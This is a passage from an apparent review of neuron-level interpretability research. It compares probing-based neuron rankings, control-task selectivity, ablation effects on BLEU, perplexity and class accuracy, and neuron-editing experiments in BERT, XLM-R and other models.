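Ridge and Lasso, which rank neurons by the weights of a linear classifier, generally score highest when another linear classifier is used to test the selected neurons. Yet Ridge agreed much less with the other rankings than PROBELESS did. Randomly selected neurons also score well, and the gap between Ridge and random neurons shrinks from 14 points with 30 neurons to 6 with 100. Fan and colleagues attribute the high random scores to the classifier's capacity to memorise the task. Redundancy would also produce these scores, since 100 random neurons may carry most of the information, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

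### Results in pretrained models

In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied both tests to four models: BERT, XLNet (another transformer), ELMo (a recurrent network) and a transformer version of ELMo. For each model, they trained a single probe on the neurons from all layers together, which came to 9,984 neurons for BERT. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking (marking where phrases begin and continue) and CCG supertagging, which gives each word a detailed label for its syntactic role.

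They masked all but the top, bottom or a random 20% of neurons. The random set is an important addition, because it shows what a probe can do with the same number of neurons and no ranking. In a separate experiment, they retrained the probe on more and more of the top neurons until its accuracy was within half a point of the full probe's. These are the results for BERT:

| Task | All neurons | Top 20%, masked | Random 20%, masked | Bottom 20%, masked | Top neurons needed after retraining |
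|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% | 400 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1% | 84.3% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 400 |
| Chunking | 95.0% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 66.8% | 1,000 |
| CCG | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% | 1,500 |

For CCG, the top 20% of neurons beat a random 20% by only 4 points. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about complex syntax is spread widely, which causes redundancy. The retraining results support this conclusion, since CCG needed 15% of BERT's neurons and a third of those in the transformer version of ELMo, while part of speech needed 4% and 6%. The masking results are harder to interpret because they depend on how widely the probe spread its weights, which varies with the strength of the penalties.

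The choice of penalties also builds in some of the gap between top and bottom. Dalvi and colleagues had chosen λ₁ and λ₂ by hand. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice by maximising

0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_free − A_all),

where A_top and A_bottom are the accuracies with the top and bottom 20% after masking, A_free is the accuracy of a probe with no penalties, and A_all is the accuracy of the penalised probe with all its neurons. The first half of the formula rewards penalties that push the top and bottom apart. When the same 20% sets then differ widely on new test data, the result holds for that probe, but the researchers had selected the probe for showing it.

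The rankings also suggest where in a network a property is easiest to read. In XLNet and both versions of ELMo, the top neurons for part of speech came mostly from lower layers and those for CCG from higher ones, while in BERT they came from every layer. These locations are approximate for a transformer. Each layer adds its output to that of the previous layers, so several layers can hold nearly the same information, and the penalties affect which copy the probe gives weight to. The number of neurons needed also varied, from few for interjections and the word "to" to many for plural proper nouns.

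### How few neurons a probe needs

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested how many neurons a probe needs across 36 languages, using fastText's word vectors and the last layer of multilingual BERT. Unlike a masked linear probe, their Gaussian probe can drop a neuron without treating an artificial zero as a real value.

On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough to capture most of what the probe could extract about a property, compared with about 10 dimensions of fastText. Two BERT neurons largely separated past from present tense in English. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues relied mainly on how much of the uncertainty about a property the probe removed, because they had found accuracy misleading. In Latin, for instance, the probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label also gives 65%, and the probe removed close to none of the uncertainty.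 With two dimensions, the probe removed an average of 31% of the uncertainty for fastText, about twice as much as for BERT, but with 50 the difference was only 5 percentage points.

This probe stops improving at 35 neurons. For grammatical case, its estimate of the information sometimes fell as the search added neurons, although adding neurons cannot reduce the true information. This happened because the probe fitted a normal distribution to values that did not follow one. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the best score reached so far at each number of neurons, so their curves level off where the raw estimates decline. Some of the levelling off may come from the probe's limits rather than a lack of further information.

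Nor does it follow that the other 733 neurons lack the property, because GAUSSIAN passes over near-copies of the neurons it has already chosen.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

In most of these studies, the same method supplied both the ranking and the probe that tested it. Antverg and Belinkov describe this as the first of two pitfalls in research on individual neurons. A high score may come from a good ranking or from a probe strong enough to do well with a bad one. A weak probe can also score poorly with a good ranking.

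Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by giving every ranking to both the LINEAR and the GAUSSIAN probe. The seven rankings were LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS in their normal order, the same three in reverse, and a random order. They trained each probe on the first k neurons of each ranking, for values of k up to 150. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT, covering nine languages, 13 properties and layers 2, 7 and 12.

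In almost half of the combinations, as one would hope, every ranking in its normal order beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking, whichever probe was used for testing.

In a second group, the GAUSSIAN probe was so strong that the ranking hardly mattered. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it scored higher with a random or reversed ranking than the LINEAR probe did with its own ranking in normal order. Earlier work took both the probe and the ranking from the same method. Here, that approach would have made a ranking that starts with the least informative neurons look better than one that starts with the most informative.

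In the third group, GAUSSIAN was the probe that failed, even with its own best neurons. LINEAR beat it using random or reversed rankings. In some of these cases, GAUSSIAN's accuracy fell as it received more neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Few or none of the informative neurons there have normally distributed values, so GAUSSIAN models them badly.

A clustering algorithm also divided the 156 combinations into groups that matched these patterns. But Antverg and Belinkov set it to find three groups, so the result is not independent evidence that there are exactly three patterns.

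Using the same probe for every ranking allows a fair comparison. Each probe did significantly better with neurons in ranked order than in random order, and significantly better in random order than in reversed order, so all three methods find neurons from which the property is easier to read. With small sets, the LINEAR probe did better with GAUSSIAN's ranking than with its own. With larger sets, it did better with its own, probably because GAUSSIAN's greedy search examines a smaller share of the possible sets as they grow and misses informative neurons that do not fit its assumed distribution. PROBELESS's ranking usually did worse than both, although its neurons had the most effect when Antverg and Belinkov edited the model itself.

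### Probes that memorise words

The GAUSSIAN probe is strong partly because it can memorise words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised control tasks to detect this. A control task gives each distinct word (word type) a random label and keeps that label in every sentence, so if "cat" is labelled a preposition, it is labelled a preposition everywhere. Knowing grammar doesn't help, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Control-task selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

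Hewitt and Liang tested probes for part of speech on ELMo's first layer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so it could have learned almost any set of tags. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on the real tags only slightly, to 97.2%, and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

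Comparing layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can change which one appears to encode a property better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

Antverg and Belinkov found that once the set of neurons passed a certain size, GAUSSIAN was less selective than LINEAR in every combination and with every ranking. This is plausible because GAUSSIAN has many more parameters. With 150 neurons, it estimates 150 means and 11,325 variances and covariances per label, while LINEAR learns 150 weights per label.

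Most combinations involving part of speech fell into the group where GAUSSIAN won with bad rankings. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to the many function words, such as pronouns and determiners, whose tags a probe can memorise. However, they had already removed labels with fewer than 100 word types, which they say mostly removes function words and makes memorising harder. It is therefore unclear how much of the pattern function words can explain. The low selectivity does not depend on this explanation, because it comes directly from the control tasks.

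Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that we cannot tell what a probe with low selectivity relied on. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study. Because another of its tests suggested the opposite, the paper challenges the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. A representation that makes each word easy to identify also makes its random label easier to learn.

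The number of neurons affects selectivity too. Durrani and colleagues found that selectivity for part of speech in BERT rose from 14.45 with all 9,984 neurons to 31.68 with the top 400, while accuracy barely changed. They take this as evidence that they selected the right neurons. But a probe with 400 inputs has less capacity to memorise, whichever neurons it receives, so the comparison should also include selectivity with 400 random neurons.

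### What remains readable after an ablation

These tests can show where a probe can decode a property and roughly how widely the property is spread, provided they include a sound baseline, a retrained probe and a random set of neurons for comparison. They cannot show whether the model uses the information there, because a probe's accuracy does not depend on the later layers.

Retraining the probe is still useful for planning an ablation of the model itself, because it shows what information would remain. In Dalvi and colleagues' translation model, a new probe recovered 87.2% of English part-of-speech tags from the bottom 20% of neurons. Zeroing the top 1,600 neurons would therefore leave most tags readable from the remaining 400. If the model still translated well, it might be using the part-of-speech information in those 400. If its translations became much worse, the cause could be the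 loss of any other information the 1,600 neurons carried.

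## Tests on overall performance

The simplest way to measure the effect of ablating neurons in the model itself is to test how much worse the model performs on the task it was trained for.

### What the scores measure

For translation, the usual score is BLEU, which compares the model's output with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Let p₁ be the share of the output's words that match words in the human translation, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the matching shares for sequences of two, three and four words. Then

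BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human translation, in which case B is lower. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, but one sentence is enough to show how the score behaves. Suppose the human translation is "the committee supported the efforts of the authorities" and the model writes "supports" instead of "supported". Then 7 of 8 words match, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 four-word sequences, and BLEU is 59.5. If the model writes "opposed" instead, the sentence means the opposite, but BLEU is still 59.5.

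The usual score for language models is perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. For image classifiers, researchers use accuracy. Both scores combine every kind of error into a single number.

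### Neurons that recur across models

Dalvi and colleagues wanted to rank neurons by their importance to the model rather than to a linguistic property, as did Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. Both groups trained several models on the same task, with different data and different random starting weights, and looked for neurons that recurred across them. They reasoned that if several models learn the same thing independently, the task probably requires it.

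Neuron 12 in one model has no special connection to neuron 12 in another, so the method has to search for each neuron's closest match. Bau and colleagues define the score of neuron i in model m as

MaxCorr(i, m) = max |ρ(x(i, m), x(j, m′))|.

Here x(i, m) is the list of the neuron's values over all the words in a text, and ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. The maximum runs over every neuron j in every other model m′. Dalvi and colleagues write the formula without the absolute value, so a neuron whose only strong correlation is negative would rank low.

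Bau and colleagues also tried three variants. MinCorr finds a neuron's best match in each of the other models and scores the neuron by the weakest of these correlations, so it scores well only if every other model has a similar neuron. LinReg predicts a neuron's activity from all the neurons in another model, so it can detect information that is spread across several neurons there. SVCCA ranks directions, which are combinations of neurons, by how well they match across models.

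A neuron's high correlation does not show that the model uses it. All the models read the same text, so they could all encode a feature of the text that none of them needs. Both groups therefore tested their rankings by ablation.

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three copied English. They ran the encoder as usual, zeroed the chosen neurons for every word of the source sentence, and then ran the decoder, which writes the translation. In an English–Spanish model with 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer, zeroing the top 10% as ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or LinReg lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 10% lowered it by 2 to 3. With SVCCA, removing only five directions lowered BLEU by 15 points.

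Dalvi and colleagues found the same pattern in their encoder of 2,000 neurons. Zeroing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5%, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by about 0.5. In their language models, perplexity rose much more when they zeroed the top-ranked neurons first than when they started from the bottom.

These experiments compare the top of a ranking with the bottom, not with a random order, so they do not show how much the top neurons differ from typical ones. Dalvi and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the top neurons are just the ones whose values vary most. A ranking by variance shared less than 10% of its top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking, and zeroing neurons in order of variance reduced performance less.

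Many of the top neurons encode information more basic than grammar, such as a word's position or identity. In the English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance of the top MaxCorr neuron. Eight of the top ten MinCorr neurons mostly encoded position, and the other two mostly encoded word identity. A model that lacks information about its source words or their order will translate badly even if its grammatical information is intact.

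Bau and colleagues also found a neuron in an English–Arabic model that tends to be positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. Its closest match in the English–French models had a correlation of −0.69, but its closest match in the copying models had a correlation of only −0.33. They suggest that tense emerges in models that translate but not in models that copy. This is indirect evidence that the translation models use tense, because the copying models were given the same verbs and would presumably also encode tense if seeing it in the text were enough. For more direct evidence, they tried to change the tense, number or gender of the translation by editing neurons, with varying success.

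### Part-of-speech neurons in a translation model

Dalvi and colleagues then tested whether the neurons a probe ranks highly also matter to the model's performance. They zeroed neurons in their English–French model in four orders: the ranking for part of speech, the ranking for semantic tags, the cross-model ranking, and the cross-model ranking in reverse. Translation quality dropped most under the cross-model order and least under its reverse. The two linguistic rankings fell in between, with the semantic ranking slightly more damaging than the one for part of speech.

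The ranking for part of speech falls between the cross-model ranking and its reverse, but a random order probably would too, since the cross-model ranking starts with neurons that matter a great deal and its reverse with neurons that hardly matter. Without a random order for comparison, the result doesn't show that the model uses part of speech, because the ranking might be no better than chance at finding neurons that matter for translation.

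Even if the ranking had clearly beaten a random order, the fall in BLEU would not show what information the model had lost. Neurons that help a probe identify a word's part of speech may do so by identifying the word. One neuron in the English–French model responds most strongly to "August", "July", "January" and other months. A probe could use it to recognise proper nouns. If zeroing it made the model mistranslate "August", BLEU would fall whether or not the model had ever used the fact that "August" is a proper noun.

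A small fall in BLEU would be just as hard to interpret. The remaining neurons might carry the same information, or the model might make grammatical errors too rare to affect the score much. For example, if an ablation changed "supported" to "supports" in one of 50 eight-word sentences and left the other 49 perfect, BLEU would fall by less than one point. To attribute a loss to part of speech, researchers would have to count part-of-speech errors separately from all others.

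### Whether selective units matter more

Research on image classifiers asks the same question in a more general form: do units that respond strongly to one kind of input matter more to the network? Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared each unit's class selectivity with the damage from ablating it. They define class selectivity as

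(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, a "unit" here means all of one filter's outputs.

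They zeroed units one at a time and measured each unit's importance by the effect on the network's test loss. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation was close to zero (0.095). In a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

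Class selectivity is an imperfect measure of how much a unit encodes. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for exactly one class has the maximum selectivity of 1 but carries only 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is equally active for five classes and silent for the rest has a selectivity of 0.38 and carries 1 bit. However, Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiments with mutual information in place of selectivity, so the amount of information in a unit was also a poor guide to its importance in these networks.

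In the CIFAR-10 networks, the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came mostly from early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even harm a network. They caution that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features. This limits how far their results apply to grammar, because a language model does not have to output parts of speech the way an image classifier has to output classes.

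### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. They studied a convolutional network, AlexNet, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Zeroing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Zeroing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

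The overall score barely moves because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers average accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units lowers overall accuracy less than removing other units does, but they found that it lowers accuracy more in the worst-affected class.

That measure has a weakness, because the worst result out of 365 will look bad partly by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the bed unit's result. With 200 test images per class, a drop of 23 points means that 46 more youth hostel images were misclassified, and the classes whose accuracy fell most were ones in which beds matter. However, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review these experiments in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* and point out that removing a unit does not always do the most damage to the class it is selective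 for.

Zhou and colleagues also zeroed units in groups, building a group for each class by repeatedly adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Zeroing five units chosen this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and zeroing ten lowered it by more than 40, while zeroing random units made almost no difference. Each class therefore depends heavily on a few units, but the experiment does not test whether selectivity can be used to find them, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy.

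Other studies found similar differences between units. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) found that zeroing class-specific neurons in an audio model changed accuracy on individual classes more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, although accuracy on some classes improved.

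Likewise, if a translation model uses a set of neurons only to choose between past and present tense, zeroing them could ruin that choice but leave most of the text, and most of the BLEU score, unaffected.

### Comparing neurons across layers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, identified redundancy as another reason why informative neurons can appear unimportant. Zeroing a single neuron often has no visible effect in a network with many redundant ones, so they ablated neurons cumulatively, starting from one end of a ranking. Their small networks had two or four hidden layers and classified digits, items of clothing or CIFAR-10 images.

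When all the neurons of a network trained to classify digits were ranked together by mutual information with the class, zeroing the least informative neurons hurt performance more than zeroing random ones. This seemed to confirm the finding of Morcos and colleagues. But when each layer was ranked and ablated separately, the more informative neurons generally mattered more.

Both results can be true at once. The following invented figures show how:

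| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class (bits) | Accuracy lost when zeroed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | 2 |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron matters more, but across the two layers together, the least informative neurons, A and B, matter most. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the digit networks, neurons in the first layer detect general features that provide little information about the digit on their own, but the second layer depends on them. Neurons in the second layer are individually more informative, but many of them duplicate each other.

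The pattern was weaker in networks with sigmoid activation functions and in those trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations. Amjad and colleagues also describe a case that no ranking of single neurons can handle. Two neurons may each be useless for predicting the class but determine it together if the class depends only on whether their values match.

Rankings for linguistic properties may have the same problem when they pool several layers, as Durrani and colleagues' rankings do. If zeroing the top-ranked neurons does little damage, they may come from layers where any single neuron matters little. A fairer comparison would zero as many random neurons in each layer as there are top-ranked neurons in that layer.

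### Networks trained to be less selective

An ablation tests a network that has already learned to work with the neuron in question. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need to develop selective units in the first place. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × (average class selectivity).

Training favours selective units when α is positive and suppresses them when α is negative. The average covers every unit except those in the output layer, which have to be selective.

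For one network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting test accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another network, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network perform worse. They also checked whether selectivity had shifted from single units to combinations of units, and found that it had fallen in the combinations too.

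These networks can therefore classify images well with very little class selectivity in single units. But an ordinary network may still use its selective units, since a network that cannot form them may learn a different method.

Selective units may also be left over from an earlier stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell in the early and middle layers. Suppressing selectivity from the start damaged the final network, but suppressing it from the fifth epoch onwards made little difference.

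Throughout training, ablating the most selective units in the early and middle layers did less damage than ablating random ones, though it did more damage in the first epochs than later. In the last group of layers, ablating selective units did more damage than ablating random ones. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in earlier layers are a vestige. If language models develop similarly, some of their neurons might encode a property that the model needed during training but no longer uses. None of these studies tested this on a language model.

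### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective neuron in a language model is the "sentiment neuron", a single neuron in an LSTM that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found could predict whether a review was positive or negative. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) removed it from the input of a sentiment classifier. The classifier's performance changed only slightly and sometimes improved. A classifier that used 100 random neurons did better than one that used the sentiment neuron.

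Leavitt and Morcos contrast this result with that of Dalvi and colleagues, who, they say, found that ablating units selective for linguistic features hurts performance more than ablating less selective ones. They call the two findings hard to reconcile. Much of the conflict disappears when tests on the probe are separated from tests on the translation model, because Dalvi and colleagues compared the top and bottom neurons in a linguistic ranking only in the probe.

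The experiment on the sentiment neuron, too, tested a classifier that takes the language model's neuron activations as input. It shows that other neurons carry information about sentiment, but not whether the language model relies on the sentiment neuron to predict text.

### Rankings tested on larger language models

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared several neuron rankings by how much ablating the neurons each one selects damages five language models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. They define a neuron differently, as one row of a weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward layer. Each row produces one number in the matrix's output, and zeroing the row and its bias fixes that number at zero. They ranked all of a model's rows together, zeroed the lowest- or highest-ranked rows, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

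Two of the rankings use only weights and activations. "Mean activation" takes the average size of a row's output, and Wanda multiplies the size of a row's weights by the size of their inputs. Two others estimate how much each row contributes to the model's own predictions. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a prediction backwards through the layers, and integrated gradients (IG) adds up the prediction's sensitivity along a path of gradually changing inputs. A "consensus" ranking combines LRP and IG. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when 30% of its rows are zeroed:

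| Ranking | Rank correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 text samples | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| IG | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |

Wanda and mean activation each rank rows in almost the same order whether they use 8 text samples or 128, but removing the rows they rank lowest destroys the model's performance. A ranking can therefore be highly reproducible and still fail to identify which rows matter. Likewise, a ranking of neurons for a linguistic property could stay the same across datasets without identifying the neurons that matter.

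The very large perplexities are not worth comparing closely. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000, lower than that of any model in the last column. Eswar and colleagues score each ranking by the difference between the two perplexities. This makes LRP look best by a wide margin, but the margin mostly reflects how strongly a broken model favors wrong tokens. The perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows is more informative, and by that measure the consensus ranking is best and IG is second.

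Eswar and colleagues also zeroed random rows as a control, which produced little or no positive difference between the two ends of the order. In a stricter control, they zeroed as many rows in each layer as IG or LRP would have, but chose them at random within the layer. With IG's layer counts, this raised perplexity from 97.8 to 1,301, so IG identifies dispensable rows within layers. With LRP's, perplexity fell from 830.4 to 459. In this model and at this level of ablation, LRP's advantage over Wanda and mean activation seems to come from the layers it selects rather than the rows it selects within them.

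Perplexity suits this comparison because the rankings are meant to reflect general importance. IG and LRP compute them from the model's loss on ordinary text, without linguistic labels. A row that matters only when a verb is far from its subject could rank among the lowest 30%, and zeroing it would hardly change the perplexity, because such verbs are rare.

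## Tests on word choice

Scores such as BLEU and perplexity cannot show whether an ablation changed a verb's tense or replaced the verb altogether. Antverg and Belinkov instead altered a model's top-ranked neurons and checked its output word by word to see whether the words changed only in the property under test. They did this to avoid judging a ranking only by what its neurons encode, which is the second of two pitfalls they describe. The first is confusing a good probe with a good ranking.

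### How the experiment counts changed words

The experiment used multilingual BERT and XLM-R, with edits in layer 2, 7 or 12. The program spaCy identified the lemma and grammatical label of every output word, but it supported only three of the nine languages from the probing tests: English, Spanish and French. Antverg and Belinkov edited number and tense in all three, and gender in Spanish and French, which makes 24 combinations of language, property and layer for each model. They used the same seven rankings as in the probing tests.

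In each trial, the model reads an ordinary sentence with every word visible. At the chosen layer, for every word that has the property, the experimenters alter the first k neurons in a ranking, so an edit for tense alters all the tensed verbs at once. The remaining layers process the altered representations, and the model outputs a word at each position.

The error rate is the share of words for which the model's output differs from the original. CLWV ("correct lemma, wrong value") is the share for which the output is a form of the same word with a different label. Suppose an edit for tense covers 100 verbs. It leaves 60 unchanged, changes only the tense of 30, as when "makes" becomes "made", and changes 10 in some other way. The error rate is then 40% and CLWV is 30%. The last 10 might include "make" in place of "makes", which is still present tense, or "prepared", which is a different verb.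 A high error rate with a low CLWV means the edit did general damage.

Even a perfect edit would not always reach a CLWV of 100%. For example, the Spanish noun "mesa" (table) is feminine and has no masculine form, so no edit can change its gender while keeping its lemma.

### Zeroing the neurons

In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, few were changes of tense, number or gender. The model mostly output common words such as "and" and "if". With 600 to 700 neurons zeroed, it made many errors, most of them nonsensical punctuation.

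If zeroing had removed only tense, many verbs would have come out in the wrong tense and CLWV would have risen. CLWV never rose much. The model kept reproducing the right word until the damage was so general that it no longer produced the verb in any tense.

The order of the neurons made no clear difference either. In some combinations, reversing the ranking even gave better results. By this test, the neurons most informative about tense mattered no more than the least informative ones.

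That is weak evidence that the model ignores them. The error rate counts only the model's first choice, so an ablation that lowers the probability of "makes" from 0.99 to 0.55 does not change it. If more than half of a layer is dispensable regardless of the order in which its neurons are ablated, the model must have plenty of other information for the task, so the test cannot distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Antverg and Belinkov compared the rankings using another kind of edit instead of zeroing.

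### Shifting the neurons towards another label

The second edit moves each neuron from its average for the word's own label towards its average for another label, and usually past it. Antverg and Belinkov call this "translation", in the geometric sense. For a word with label z and a new label z′, neuron i becomes

h′(i) = h(i) + α(i) × (q(z′, i) − q(z, i)),

where q(z, i) is the neuron's average over all training words with label z. The coefficient α(i) depends on the neuron's rank. It equals β for the first neuron and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the last. With a coefficient of 1, an average past-tense word ends up exactly at the present-tense average, and any larger coefficient overshoots it.

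Antverg and Belinkov chose a β of 8 after trying values from 1 to 12 on development data. Low values changed few labels, while higher values changed more but also caused more unrelated errors.

This edit had a much larger effect than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 PROBELESS neurons gave an error rate of 49% and a CLWV of 37%, so about three quarters of the changed words kept their lemma and changed only their gender. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1% and a CLWV of 0%. In *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier workshop version of the study, Antverg and Belinkov report that an edit for tense can turn "using" into "used" and "think" into "thought".

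As the edit covered more neurons, CLWV rose and then levelled off or fell slightly, while the error rate continued to grow. The neurons added after that point contributed only damage. Antverg and Belinkov therefore compared the rankings where CLWV levels off, which they define as the first point followed by two increases of less than 5% each. These are the results for two properties in multilingual BERT, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets:

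| Property | Layer | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |

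For English tense, LINEAR reached a slightly higher CLWV than PROBELESS in every layer, but it needed 50 or 60 neurons where PROBELESS needed 30. For Spanish number, PROBELESS was clearly ahead in layers 2 and 12. Edits based on PROBELESS also caused more errors of other kinds than edits based on the other two rankings, so some of the neurons it selects must affect more than the property under test.

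Some properties hardly changed under intervention. For English number, the highest CLWV in multilingual BERT was 17%, and GAUSSIAN reached only 2% in layer 2. For French tense, the highest was 15%. Antverg and Belinkov note that these properties seem harder to control, but do not explain why.

### How the rankings compare in other models

PROBELESS loses much of its lead in XLM-R. Antverg and Belinkov then repeated the test on three BERT-style models trained on English, Spanish or French alone, to break the tie between PROBELESS and LINEAR. Counting the highest CLWV in each of the 24 combinations, from their rounded figures, gives these totals:

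| Highest CLWV | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R | Single-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBELESS | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| LINEAR | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| GAUSSIAN | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tie | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The largest reversal in XLM-R is for English tense in layer 7, where LINEAR reached a CLWV of 34% and PROBELESS 9%. GAUSSIAN had the lowest CLWV in all 24 XLM-R combinations. In the French model, PROBELESS did worst or tied for worst on tense in every layer, scoring 13%, 9% and 13% to LINEAR's 36%, 17% and 31%.

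CLWV was generally higher in the single-language models, reaching 61%, and it levelled off after fewer neurons. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to the models' relative simplicity and smaller vocabularies.

Some of the low figures may come from the rule for choosing the comparison point, which can stop at an early plateau. For Spanish tense in layer 2 of XLM-R, the rule stopped GAUSSIAN at zero neurons. Shifting the first few neurons had no effect in that case, but shifting more might have.

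### Whether encoded and used information differ

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded information and used information overlap but are not the same. The best evidence is GAUSSIAN's ranking. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate on GAUSSIAN's selection than on LINEAR's own. The same probe was used on both selections, so the Gaussian probe's tendency to memorise words cannot explain the difference. Yet GAUSSIAN's neurons gave the least control over the output in almost every combination. PROBELESS usually did worse than the other two in the probing tests and better in the editing tests. The two kinds of test therefore favour different rankings, which suggests that the most informative neurons are not always the ones the model relies on most.

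Antverg and Belinkov take GAUSSIAN's poor control of the output as further evidence that its success in the probing tests came from its probe rather than its ranking. That may be true for large sets of neurons, but it does not fit the results for small sets, where GAUSSIAN's ranking also helped a different probe.

However, the comparison is flawed because the edit does not treat the rankings equally. PROBELESS ranks neurons by the distance between their averages for each label, and the edit moves each neuron in proportion to the same distance. For a property with two labels, PROBELESS therefore selects the neurons that the edit will move furthest and gives the largest coefficients to those with the largest distances. At a given strength and number of neurons, no other ranking can produce a larger total movement. Some of PROBELESS's advantage may come from the size of the edit rather than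 from how much the model relies on the selected neurons.

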